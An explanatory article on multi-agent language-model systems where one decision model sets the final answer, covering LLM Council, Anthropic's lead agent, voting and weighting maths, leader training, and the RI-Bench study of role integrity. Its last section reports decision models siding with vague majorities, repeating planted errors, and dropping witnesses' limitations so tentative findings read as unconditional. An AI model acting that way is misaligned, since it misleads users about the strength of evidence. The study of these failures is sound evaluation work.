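# Giving one AI model the final decision over a team of advisor models

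## What it means to give one model the final decision

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Developers often run several of them on one task. Some models search for material, some propose answers, some look for mistakes, and a controlling program passes text between them. The user usually expects one answer, so the designers have to choose how the team arrives at it. A common choice is to give one model the final decision. The other models advise it, and whatever it writes becomes the system's answer.

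These teams are made up of agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering article by the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". On each pass through the loop, the model calls a tool such as web search, reads the result and chooses its next step. A multi-agent system consists of several agents working together. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, distinguish single-agent from multi-agent systems by counting the places where reasoning happens. One model that searches, criticises its own draft and rewrites it is still a single agent, because everything runs in one sequential loop. Some of the "agents" in this literature don't meet Anthropic's definition, because they answer a single prompt and call no tools.

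### Roles and powers

The *decision model* is the model whose output becomes the system's answer. An *advisor* supplies answers, evidence or recommendations but cannot make the final decision. A *critic* is an advisor whose task is to find faults in a draft.

Researchers have no agreed vocabulary for these roles. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) surveyed 52 systems in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* and found at least thirteen names for the deciding agent, including leader, judge, commander, planner and inspector. One system gave the final say to an agent called "critic". Zhao and colleagues call this arrangement dictatorial, a term from social choice theory (the study of how individual preferences turn into group decisions), and it was the most common method in their survey. In the version they call blind, the dictator's preference becomes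 the group's decision without any consultation. An informed dictator reads the others' ballots before deciding, so only this version has advisors.

Titles such as "manager" or "orchestrator" don't specify which powers a model has. It may assign work to other models. It may hold *revision authority*, the power to reject another model's work and require a revision. Or it may hold *final authority*, the power to set the system's answer regardless of the other models' answers. Designers often give these powers to the same model, but they can separate them. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) treats the hierarchy of control and the delegation of tasks as separate axes.

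A model can have clear authority to demand revisions but only partial authority over the final decision, as in an experiment by Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*. Their teams write market reports on laptops from product specifications and customer reviews. Each team has a Researcher, an Analyst, a Writer, a Critic and a Manager, and the Writer always writes the report. In the flat version, the Manager passes work forward in a fixed order and may comment, but its prompt gives it no authority to reject work. In the hierarchical version, the Manager may reject any worker's output and name what the worker must fix, at most twice per run. The Critic's approval ends a hierarchical run at once, so the Manager decides whether the report is finished only when that approval is missing. The Manager ended 13 of the 43 hierarchical runs without the Critic's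 approval and before using both of its rejections.

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) study the opposite case in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*. Five peer models each answer a question and give their reasons. A "representative agent" then reads the question and the five opinions, in random order, and makes the final judgement alone. This is its only authority, since it doesn't assign work to the peers or send anything back to them.

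An orchestrator can also run a team without deciding anything of substance. In the scheme that Kim and colleagues use, the designer sets how the orchestrator combines the other agents' outputs, whether it can override them, whether memory carries over between rounds, and what ends the process. The orchestrator has final authority only if it can override the other agents. Without that power, an orchestrator set up to count votes only reports the result.

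### One request through LLM Council

LLM Council is a good example of giving one model the final decision because it is simple. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, released the small program in November 2025. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025), a post on a linguistics blog, reproduces his description, in which several models answer, they review and rank each other's work, and "a Chairman LLM produces the final response". Karpathy wrote it over a weekend to read books alongside several models, and promised no support for it.

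Suppose a reader asks for an explanation of a difficult chapter. The program sends the question to four models at the same time. VentureBeat reported that the default models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Each model receives only the question, without the other models' answers or any mention of a council or a Chairman.

The program then relabels the four answers as Response A to Response D and sends them all back to all four models. Each model describes the strengths and weaknesses of every response, including its own, then ranks them from best to worst. Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) adapted the code for written cases of eye disease in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, and they explain that the labels prevent bias from model names. The labels don't hide a model's style, so models could still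 favor their own answers to some extent. Karpathy's impression was that the models were often willing to rank another model's answer above their own.

After eight calls to models, the program makes its ninth to the Chairman. It sends the original question, the four answers and the four reviews, with an instruction to merge them into one answer that represents the collective wisdom of the council. The program also works out an average rank for each answer, so one that came first, second, first and third would score 1.75. The Chairman can follow the ranking, blend two answers or write something that no advisor proposed. In Karpathy's version, the answers are no longer anonymous at this stage, because his code lists them for the Chairman under their models' names. Misaghi and colleagues hid the names even from their chair, but their chair was one of the four members, so it judged its own answer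 along with the others.

The user then reads the Chairman's text, which no advisor has seen or had a chance to object to. The Chairman cannot request a fifth answer or ask Grok to reconsider a doubtful passage. It has the same single power as the representative agent of Ko and colleagues, but richer material to work from.

The answer that advisor models rank highest may not be the one a person finds most useful. Karpathy said the models kept praising GPT-5.1 as the most insightful, but he found it too wordy and preferred Gemini's more condensed answers. VentureBeat took this as a hint that models share biases, for instance towards long answers, though one reader's preference over some book chapters is weak evidence for that. In the eye-disease study, which had correct diagnoses to check against, the councils beat the average of their members.

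### A lead agent that delegates

In the research system that Anthropic described in June 2025, one model also writes the final text, but it gets its material differently. A lead agent reads the user's request and makes a plan. It saves the plan to an external memory because the system cuts off the agent's working text beyond 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and could lose the plan. It then creates subagents, which search in parallel and return their findings. The lead agent combines the findings and, if it decides it needs more research, can create more subagents or change its strategy. Once the lead agent has enough information, a separate citation agent adds sources to the claims in the report.

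LLM Council's advisors all answer the same question, so the Chairman can compare four complete attempts. Anthropic's subagents each work on one part of a task, so the lead agent mostly has nothing to compare a finding with, and the quality of the findings depends heavily on its instructions. In early versions, the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. To remedy this, Anthropic had the lead agent give every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task.

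This lead agent therefore assigns work and decides the substance of the answer. It is less clear whether it can order a subagent to revise its work. In the workflow that Anthropic describes, the lead agent responds to a gap in the findings by making a new assignment rather than telling the same subagent to redo its report.

### Other ways to settle an answer

A *single agent* does everything in one loop, so it has no advice to combine but also no second opinion. In an *independent structure*, several models work without communicating and a fixed rule merges their outputs. Kim and colleagues use a very crude rule, joining the outputs end to end without comparing them, to isolate the effect of parallel work. In *peer discussion*, models exchange messages as equals, usually over several rounds, until they agree or vote. A *hybrid* keeps a central decision model and also lets the advisors exchange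 some messages directly.

Voting is a way to settle the final decision, and it can follow either independent work or a discussion. As Zhao and colleagues use the terms, plurality voting picks the option with the most first choices, majority voting requires more than half of them, and consensus requires all of them. If five advisors split two, one, one and one, the option with two votes wins under plurality voting, but no option wins under the other two rules.

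In a *centralised structure*, all advice goes to one decision model. LLM Council is close to a hybrid because its advisors read one another's answers, but it is still centralised because they never reply to one another and everything they write goes to the Chairman.

These structures also differ in how much computation they need. If each agent takes k steps, a single agent needs about k model calls. A team of n agents working independently needs about n × k, plus a merging step. A centralised team that goes through r rounds needs about r × n × k, plus the orchestrator's own calls, and a discussion of d rounds needs about d × n × k. Four agents taking five steps each over two rounds make roughly forty calls, while a single agent makes five. Fair comparisons have to correct for this, as Kim and colleagues do by giving the single agent proportionally more steps.

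### The case for a final authority, and the worries

One argument for giving one model the final decision is coherence. Agachan and colleagues draw on a theory of human organisations by Kocak, Levinthal and Puranam, in which a team of equals reaches agreement, but tends to settle on something vague and averaged. A leader with a stable belief helps the team agree on a definite position. The theory assumes that people who defer to a leader revise their beliefs. Agachan and colleagues doubt that this carries over to language models, which may comply without revising theirs.

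A related argument from voting theory is that majority votes between pairs of options can give a circular result, whereas a single ranking cannot. If three advisors rank three options as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Zhao and colleagues also say that with a blind dictator, unlike with plurality voting, an irrelevant extra option cannot change which of two others comes out ahead. That guarantee does not extend to a decision model that reads what its advisors wrote before deciding, because an argument for a hopeless option may still affect how it compares the other two.

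A central model can also act as a check on errors. When a program joins the outputs of independent agents end to end, one agent's mistake goes straight into the result. In a centralised team, every output passes through the orchestrator, which Kim and colleagues regard as a point where the team can catch mistakes before they spread. This check is only as good as the orchestrator's ability to recognise mistakes. A central model can also end the process as soon as it judges the material sufficient, whereas equals may need many rounds to reach a majority. Zhao and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of dictatorial methods, grant that these methods often use little computation.

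The most immediate worry is that the decision model becomes a bottleneck. Anthropic reported that its lead agent waited for each batch of subagents to finish and could not redirect them in the meantime, so one slow search could hold up the entire system. The decision model's judgement can also be a bottleneck, because the advisors have to compress their findings into messages, one model has to weigh them all, and no other model checks its decision. Zhao and colleagues consider the method fragile for this reason, and Ko and colleagues found that a decision model's accuracy fell as more of its advisors argued for a wrong answer.

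Giving one model the final decision can also narrow the range of ideas. Four advisors may bring four approaches, but the system produces one text. That is the purpose when a question has one right answer, but for a research plan or a product design, the discarded approaches may have been worth keeping. If the same model decides every time, its preferences will recur in everything the system produces. In the organisational theory, the extreme case is called entrapment, where the team settles so quickly on a mediocre answer that it stops searching.

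Finally, advisors may slant their work towards what the decision model appears to favour. Agachan and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained on human feedback tended to comply when an authoritative prompt corrected them. The scope for this depends on the design. LLM Council's advisors see no sign of a Chairman when they write their answers and never learn what it decided, so only their earlier training could tilt those answers. In the laptop experiment, the program puts the Manager's directive in the text the Writer works from, but the Writer faces no penalty for ignoring it. If the Writer complies anyway, a reader cannot tell from the new draft alone whether the Manager's objection was sound.

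## How a decision model combines advice

How a decision model can use advice depends on what the controlling program passes to it. The program may pass on only the advisors' answers, or also their reasons, confidence and names.

### What the decision model receives

In the simplest centralised team in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026), six advisors judge whether a claim is true and report to a seventh agent, the hub. Each report contains a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, a justification of fewer than 100 words and the advisor's identifier. The hub is prompted to treat the reports as additional evidence and to judge on the merits instead of following the majority.

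In *How to Train a Leader* (Estornell, Ton and colleagues, 2025), the decision model, called the leader, reads each advisor's complete worked solution but no confidence score. The researchers also tried giving it only the reasoning or only the final answers. Both together usually worked best. Reasoning alone usually beat answers alone, except on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where answers alone did better. Estornell and colleagues suggest that a stated answer can bias the leader towards a wrong conclusion, whereas reasoning without an answer encourages it to check the steps.

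An advisor's name helps only if the decision model has some idea how good that advisor is at the task. Hiding names may not prevent favouritism. In the study by Han and colleagues, hubs agreed more often with advisors that ran on their own underlying model, even though the reports carried only an identifier.

### Selecting an answer or writing a new one

A decision model may be free to select one advisor's answer, merge several or write its own, as LLM Council's Chairman is. When every advisor is wrong, a model that can only select will be wrong too, while one that writes its own answer may be right. But a model that writes its own answer may also be wrong when every advisor is right, which can't happen if it only selects.

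Estornell and colleagues compared these methods on BBH, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) and MATH (competition math problems). One baseline, the "Deferral Leader", reads all the advisors' solutions and is trained to pick one. It scored 75.0% on MMLU, 77.5% on BBH and 72.0% on MATH. A leader trained to write its own answer did better on all three, scoring 78.2%, 88.2% and 76.2%. An untrained leader that wrote its own answer did worse than the Deferral Leader, scoring 73.1%, 76.4% and 69.7%.

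Freedom to write helped only after training, and even that comparison is confounded because the two leaders were trained differently. Estornell and colleagues adjusted only the selector's last two layers, but put the writing leader through a longer procedure that also improved its own problem-solving. When they repeated the experiment with a different model as leader, the selector and the trained writer scored about the same on MATH, at 70.1% and 69.7%.

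### Three advisors who are each right 70% of the time

To see how good a decision model has to be, suppose three advisors each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that one advisor's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, exactly two with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, exactly one with probability 0.189, and none with probability 0.027. A majority vote is correct when at least two are right, which happens 78.4% of the time.

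A decision model can replace the vote, accepting unanimous answers and picking a side when the advisors split, which happens on 63% of questions. If the model picks correctly in a share q of those splits, its accuracy is 0.343 + 0.63q. It beats the vote only if q is above 0.7, because the majority is right in 70% of splits. Accuracy is 84.7% at q = 0.8 and 72.1% at q = 0.6. If the model follows a random advisor each time, q is about 0.57 and accuracy is 70%, the same as a single advisor's. Accuracy can't exceed 97.3%, because the model is wrong whenever all three advisors are wrong.

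To beat the vote, the decision model must sometimes overrule the majority, which is risky because most majorities are right. If it overrules one correct majority in ten, its accuracy falls by 4.4 percentage points, and it must then overrule more than 23% of the wrong majorities to do better than the vote.

These figures change a little on questions with more than two options, because two mistaken advisors may choose different wrong answers and leave no majority. A decision model that writes its own answer could also be right in some of the cases where all three advisors fail, but this would add at most 2.7 points in this example.

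*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that when advisors are independent and equally accurate, no rule based only on their answers can beat a majority vote. To get q above 0.7, a decision model therefore needs other information, such as a flaw in an advisor's reasoning, its own knowledge of the answer, or the fact that one advisor is especially good at this kind of question.

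### When advisors make the same mistakes

Independent errors are a strong assumption for language models, which may have learned from much the same text. Suppose that on half of all questions the three advisors are either all right (70% of the time) or all wrong (30%), and that on the other half they err independently. Each advisor remains 70% accurate, but the share of questions on which all three are wrong rises from 2.7% to about 16.4%. The majority vote's accuracy falls to 74.2%.

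The decision model's accuracy is now 0.5215 + 0.315q. It still needs q above 0.7 to beat the vote, but it has half as many splits on which to improve, and its overall accuracy can't exceed 83.7%. A model with q = 0.8 now beats the vote by about 3 points, down from 6.

Shared mistakes can also make a good decision model more valuable. If all three advisors are right on 55% of questions, and each of the three possible pairs gives the same wrong answer on another 15% while the third advisor is right, every advisor is again right 70% of the time. The vote is now right only 55% of the time, which is worse than any single advisor. But at least one advisor is always right, so a decision model that picks correctly in 80% of splits would score 91%.

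The errors are positively correlated in both examples, so a designer can't tell from this alone whether a decision model is worth having. Two things matter more: how often at least one advisor gives the correct answer, and whether the decision model can recognise that answer when most advisors disagree with it.

### Weighting advisors of unequal ability

If some advisors are better than others, counting their votes equally wastes information. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) derives the best rule for choosing between two equally likely options with independent advisors. The rule gives each advisor a weight of log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability that the advisor is right. It then adds up the weights for each option and chooses the option with the larger total.

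The odds that the advisor is right are p/(1−p). We combine independent evidence by multiplying odds, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. An advisor that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because its answer is evidence for the opposite answer.

If one advisor is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 79.2% of the time, while following the expert alone is right 90% of the time. The formula also favours the expert, giving it a weight of log 9 (about 2.20) and each of the others a weight of log 1.5 (about 0.41). When both weaker advisors disagree with the expert, the expert is still right four times out of five. It would take six weaker advisors, all in agreement, to outweigh the expert.

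The most accurate advisor should not always overrule the others. If three advisors err independently and have accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the two weaker ones together have more log-odds weight than the strongest (1.69 against 1.39), and a majority vote is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 80% for the strongest advisor alone.

Ai and colleagues extend the rule to questions with K options by giving an advisor with accuracy p a weight of log((K−1)p/(1−p)). Agreement counts for more when there are more options, because two independent advisors that are both wrong are less likely to choose the same wrong answer. If one advisor has an accuracy of 0.9 and two others that agree with each other have accuracies of 0.6, the stronger advisor outweighs the pair on a four-option question, ties with them at five options, and is outweighed at six. This also depends on independence, because if one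 wrong option is especially plausible, two advisors may agree only because both chose it.

#### Knowing who is competent

The gain from weighting depends on whether the decision model can identify the expert. In the team with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, following a weaker advisor by mistake lowers accuracy to 60%, far below the vote. A model that always follows the advisor it believes is the expert must pick the right one at least 64% of the time to match the vote.

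A designer can estimate an advisor's accuracy from its past answers, but estimates from short records are unreliable. An advisor that has answered all five of its questions correctly has an estimated accuracy of 100%, which gives it an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, show that when a decision-maker has only such records, no rule is best for every set of true accuracies. For very short records, they analyse a cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. This avoids infinite weights but undervalues experts. Even with accurate estimates, five agreeing advisors with an accuracy of 0.6 would overrule one with an accuracy of 0.9 (0.5 against 0.4), although the optimal weights favour the expert.

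Checking past answers also requires someone to know the correct ones. Ai and colleagues avoid this by estimating accuracy from how often models agree. On yes-or-no questions, an advisor with 90% accuracy agrees with an independent advisor with 60% accuracy on 58% of questions, while two independent advisors with 60% accuracy agree on 52%. With three independent advisors that are all better than chance, the agreement rates between each pair are enough to work out all three accuracies. They report that their methods consistently beat majority voting on MMLU, a dataset of preferences between answers, and maternal health data. Models that often make the same mistakes also agree often, so this approach can overestimate their accuracy, although Ai and colleagues do extend their theory to advisors that are not independent.

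#### Advisors who defer to one another

Advisors can also lose their independence by copying a colleague. Nitzan and Paroush's later paper, *The significance of independent decisions* (1984), considers people who form their own views but may vote according to someone else's. It proves that this copying cannot improve the group's decision if the group uses the best rule for independent votes and nobody's underlying skill changes.

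However, deference can help a group that has to use a poor rule for combining advice. If the two weaker advisors in the 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 team copy the expert, the accuracy of a majority vote rises from 79.2% to 90%. A decision model that already knew the right weights would gain nothing from the copying, and it would no longer see when the others disagreed. The theorem does not cover advisors who become more accurate by learning from a discussion, and that improvement is one of the main reasons for letting models talk to each other.

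### A pooling rule based on stated confidence

Han and colleagues use the advisors' own confidence in place of known accuracies. Their program calculates a score for the hub:

s = [α·p₀·y₀ + (1 − α)·Σpⱼyⱼ] / [α·p₀ + (1 − α)·Σpⱼ + ε]

Here y₀ is the hub's own verdict on the claim, 0 for true and 1 for false, and p₀ is its stated confidence. The verdict and confidence of advisor j are yⱼ and pⱼ, and Σ sums over the advisors. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the hub relies on its own verdict. The numerator is the support for "false" and the denominator is the total support for either verdict, so s is the share for "false". The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. If s is at least 0.5, the team's answer is "false".

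Suppose the hub believes a claim with confidence 0.9. Two advisors agree with confidence 0.8 each, and four disagree with confidence 0.6 each. At α = 0.75, the support for "false" is 0.25 × 2.4 = 0.6 out of a total of 1.675, which gives a score of 0.36, so the team calls the claim true. At α = 0.25, the same reports give a score of 0.56, so the team calls it false.

When all agents are equally confident, the hub's verdict counts as much as α/(1−α) advisors. At α = 0.5, the hub has no special weight, and the rule is a confidence-weighted vote among seven agents. At α = 0.75, the hub's verdict is worth three votes, so six united advisors can still outvote it. Han and colleagues call this setting "self-reliant", and it usually gave the best accuracy of the five values they tried. They call α = 1 "fully independent" because the formula gives the advisors no weight, but the hub's prompt includes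 their reports, which can still influence its verdict.

Compared with the optimal weights, this rule also treats high and low confidence too much alike. It gives an advisor with confidence 0.9 only 1.5 times the weight of one with confidence 0.6, whereas the log-odds formula would give it 5.4 times the weight. Suppose three advisors report their true accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. At α = 0.5, the weaker two together outweigh the expert by 1.2 to 0.9, so the team's accuracy is again 79.2%, the same as under a simple majority vote. If the expert is the hub, raising α above about 0.57 lets it outweigh the other two. If a weaker agent is the hub, raising α reduces the expert's relative weight.

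An advisor's stated confidence may not match its accuracy. Han and colleagues acknowledge that stated confidence may partly reflect an assertive style, in which case the rule favors the advisors that sound most certain.

Most decision models read the advice and write an answer without using an explicit formula, so nobody can read off how much weight each advisor received. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) describes two systems that combine results by having a model summarize them, and calls this approach "lossy and uncalibrated". Among 84 selected works, Zhang found no system that explicitly models how uncertain its sub-agents' claims are.

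### Training the leader and leaving the team alone

Developers can also train a decision model to use advice better. They could train the whole team, but this is expensive and can be unstable. Zhang describes training only the orchestrator, with the other agents frozen, as the cheapest and most common approach. Estornell and colleagues do this using a method called Multi-agent guided Leader Policy Optimization (MLPO).

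The main team has three advisors, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, and a second copy of Qwen serves as leader. The advisors first solve the problem separately. The leader reads their solutions, reasons about them and writes an answer. Each advisor then revises its solution after seeing the leader's output, and the leader reads the revised solutions and answers again. After five rounds, the leader's latest answer is final.

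#### The training steps

The first phase teaches the leader to correct itself. An untrained leader answers each training problem 16 times while seeing the advisors' solutions. The researchers discard the problems it never solves. For those it sometimes solves, they take one right and one wrong attempt and have a model write a solution that begins with the wrong reasoning, then identifies the mistake and corrects it. They then fine-tune the leader on these solutions and on correct solutions to the problems it always solves.

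The second phase is reinforcement learning, in which the leader tries answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Every advisor solves each problem four times, producing four sets of advice per problem. The researchers remove problems on which at least 75% of the advisors' solutions are right. Keeping these problems lowered accuracy on BBH from 88.2% to 86.9%, perhaps because easy problems train the leader to accept its advisors' solutions too readily.

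The leader then writes a group of answers to the same problem, given the same advice. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, plus a further reward for using the required format. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group average. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25 (ignoring the format reward), so a correct answer scores +0.75 and an incorrect one −0.25. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, with a limit on how much one update can change the model. There is no reward for agreeing with an advisor or overruling one, so the leader can learn any use of the advice that leads to correct answers.

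#### Results with Qwen as leader

| Method | MMLU | BBH | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen, one answer | 73.4% | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Untrained leader with team | 73.1% | 76.4% | 69.7% |
| Debate, three different models | 77.1% | 78.5% | 65.3% |
| Debate, three copies of Qwen | 75.9% | 79.9% | 72.0% |
| Trained leader, one answer without team | 75.7% | 85.5% | 72.9% |
| Trained leader with team | 78.2% | 88.2% | 76.2% |

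An untrained leader gained little from its team, and nothing on MMLU. With training, the leader beat the better of the two debates by 8.3 points on BBH and 4.2 on MATH, but by only 1.1 on MMLU. Almost all of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, the second phase of training, since a leader with only the first phase scored 74.1% on BBH, 76.2% on MATH and 71.3% on MMLU. A leader with only the second phase scored 75.9% on MMLU, below the debate between different models. The fully trained leader also kept its advantage on all three benchmarks when every method was allowed 40 model outputs per question and took a majority vote over its final answers.

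The debate scores on MATH resemble the example of the expert and two weaker advisors. Answering alone, Qwen solved 66.6% of the problems, while Gemma and Llama each solved about 47%. A debate among the three scored 65.3%, slightly worse than Qwen alone. The trained leader used the same mixed team without this loss.

Training also made the leader better at solving problems alone, which accounts for much of its improvement. For comparison, Estornell and colleagues trained a Qwen model to revise its own earlier solutions, with no advisors at any stage. After five rounds it scored 76.2% on MMLU, 85.7% on BBH and 72.0% on MATH. The leader with a mixed team scored 2.0, 2.5 and 4.2 points higher, respectively. These differences are a fairer estimate of what the other models contributed than the trained team's full lead over untrained Qwen, which is 15 points on BBH.

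The mix of advisors mattered on two of the benchmarks. A leader trained with three copies of Qwen as its advisors scored 74.2% on MMLU and 81.6% on BBH, well below the leader with a mixed team. This fits the idea that copies of one model tend to get the same questions wrong. On MATH, where Qwen was by far the strongest advisor, the identical team did as well as the mixed one, at 76.7%.

#### Results with other leaders

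The method worked less well when another model was the leader. With Gemma as leader, the trained system still beat both debates on BBH and MATH. On MMLU it scored 75.0%, about the same as untrained Gemma alone (74.8%) and below a debate among three copies of Gemma (77.6%). With Llama as leader, it scored 5.8 points higher than an untrained leader on MATH, but the debate among three different models scored higher on both MMLU (77.1% to 74.1%) and BBH (78.5% to 77.1%).

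Estornell and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning may make the best leaders, because a leader has to work through the advisors' arguments. The results are consistent with that, but they come from only three small models, and the far larger models in commercial use may handle advice differently.

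## How faithfully decision models use the advice they receive

Accuracy scores, such as those of Estornell and colleagues, don't measure how a decision model uses its advice. A model that weighs every argument will often give the same answer as one that only counts votes. To tell them apart, researchers can keep the question fixed, change one thing about the advice and see whether the output changes.

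Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, with eight models and 12,392 episodes (an episode is one run of a model through one case). Their benchmark, RI-Bench, is named after "role integrity", which a model has if it still does the job its role requires when it acts on other models' work.

### Three jobs with a duty towards the advice

RI-Bench bases its tests on institutions whose rules say how the person in charge must treat the material submitted to them. A conference chair has to weigh the reviewers' arguments, a judge has to check what counsel claim, and the chair of a parliamentary committee has to report the evidence with the caveats witnesses attached to it. Xie and colleagues prepared all the advice beforehand, so the decision model works from documents rather than live advisors. It gets a folder of case files and can only list, search and read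 them. In the median episode it opened every file, so unread advice does not usually explain the failures.

Each peer-review case is a real submission to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and includes the full paper and the authors' reply to their reviewers. A model wrote new reviews of nearly equal length in two styles. Specific reviews cite the paper's content, while generic ones rely on stock phrases. An area chair agent reads everything and writes a recommendation. A program chair agent then reads the same files and the recommendation, and makes the final decision.

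The main version uses 118 papers and treats the conference's actual decision as the reference. In the control package, three specific reviews support the actual decision and one generic review opposes it. In the adversarial package, three generic reviews oppose the actual decision and one specific review supports it. Xie and colleagues count a failure when the final decision matches the generic majority.

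In the court test, the model rules on 120 real US Supreme Court cases from the facts, the legal question and excerpts from both sides' arguments. Xie and colleagues changed one procedural fact in one side's excerpts, most often what the lower court had decided, and left the correct version in the record. They ran each case twice, once with the error in the excerpts of the side that really won and once with it in those of the side that lost. A ruling fails if it repeats the false statement as fact.

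The parliamentary test uses 120 inquiries by committees of the UK Parliament. For each inquiry, Xie and colleagues took one factual claim from the written evidence of each of two witnesses on opposite sides. They rewrote each claim to include two limitations, such as a small sample or a restriction to one region. A claim that the committee's report cites counts as a success if the report keeps at least one of the limitations, and as a failure if it drops both. Claims that the report leaves out aren't counted.

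Every model worked through the cases with each of two prompts. The role-only prompt gives just the role and the task, and the other adds a list of the role's duties. In this table, the figure before an arrow comes from the role-only prompt and the figure after it from the prompt with duties. Columns without arrows use the role-only prompt.

| Model | Followed generic majority | Same decision from the paper alone | Repeated planted error | Dropped both limitations |
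|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% → 19% | 20% | 2% | 20% → 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% → 25% | 35% | 0% | 34% → 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 47% → 30% | 40% | 1% | 44% → 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50% → 36% | 36% | 3% | 45% → 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38% → 29% | 21% | 2% | 48% → 29% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 43% → 23% | 29% | 7% | 65% → 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% → 27% | 42% | 4% | 60% → 61% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71% → 33% | 25% | 5% | 57% → 34% |
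| All eight | 48% → 28% | 31% | 3% | 47% → 33% |

### Three vague reviewers against one specific reviewer

With the role-only prompt, the program chair followed the generic majority in 457 of 944 decisions (48%). It would have made some of those decisions the same way without any reviews, because conference decisions are debatable and a model may disagree with one after reading the paper. As a control, Xie and colleagues showed the models only the paper. The models contradicted the actual decision 31% of the time, so the generic majority added 17 percentage points.

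The headline range of 20% to 71% partly reflects how often the models erred without seeing the generic majority. Claude Opus 5 contradicted the actual decision on 20% of papers whether or not it saw the majority, so the majority had no net effect on its error rate. GLM-5.3's rate rose from 25% without the majority to 71% with it, so most of its failures came from the reviews.

The two packages differ in scores, arguments and level of detail, and further controls help to separate these effects. Removing every numeric score reduced how often the models followed the majority by only 3 points, so they were responding mainly to the text of the reviews. When two specific reviews opposed two generic ones, the models favoured the specific side. If the specific reviews argued for the actual decision, the models sided with them 86% of the time, compared with 69% when judging from the paper alone. If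 the specific reviews argued for the opposite decision, the models sided with them 51% of the time, compared with 31% from the paper alone. The models can therefore tell a detailed review from a vague one, but larger majorities tend to outweigh this preference. In a smaller run with 30 papers and four models, the models sided with two generic reviewers over one specific reviewer 28% of the time, with three 53% of the time and with four 62% of the time.

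Following the generic majority may not have been a mistake. In a pilot check, two machine-learning annotators read four of the papers and rated individual points from the specific reviewer and from one of the generic reviewers. Both found more accurate points in the specific review. But when they judged each side as a whole, one annotator found the majority better grounded on all four papers, and the other on three. Four papers are too few to settle the question, but the result is a reason to treat the actual decision as a reference point rather than as the right answer.

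Xie and colleagues also tried a version with real votes. They kept the original three-to-one split on 119 submissions and moved the specific reviews from the majority to the minority. With the role-only prompt, the decision stayed the same in 691 of 711 pairs. This version of the test can't separate pure vote counting from ignoring the reviews and judging the papers well. Both would change few decisions, and they would often reach the same ones, because the real majority agreed with the actual decision on 78% of the papers.

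The second decision model, the program chair, hardly worked as a check on the first, the area chair. It had all the files that the area chair had used, yet it agreed with the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 adversarial episodes. When its list of duties included overriding recommendations based only on vote counts, it still agreed in 891 of 939.

### Planted errors and dropped qualifications

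The judges did much better, repeating the planted error in 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%), far below the 20% that Xie and colleagues had set in advance as the threshold for a substantial failure. The two GLM models and Qwen made 81 of those 111 rulings. It made no difference whether the error was on the winning or the losing side.

Most judges corrected counsel's error without mentioning it. With the role-only prompt, 86% of rulings did this, and only 9% named the mistake and rejected it. Claude Opus 5 was the exception, naming the mistake in 53% of its rulings. A silent correction keeps the error out of the answer, but the user doesn't learn that an advisor was unreliable.

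The models are probably less careful elsewhere than the 2.9% suggests. The judge's instructions were to begin with the case's history, including the lower court's holding, and about 90% of the planted errors concerned the lower court's decision or the stage the case had reached. Following them therefore usually led the model to the fact that Xie and colleagues had altered, and the correct version was in the files. The models may also have remembered some of these cases from their training. A flaw in counsel's legal reasoning would be harder to catch because no file contains the correct version.

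The committee chairs lost far more. With the role-only prompt, they omitted both of the witness's limitations from 410 of the 877 claims they cited, turning tentative findings into unconditional ones. A reader would see no sign of this in the finished report, because the claims are genuine and the report cites them. The chairs also left out more than half of the 1,920 claims, which isn't necessarily a fault, because a report has to be selective.

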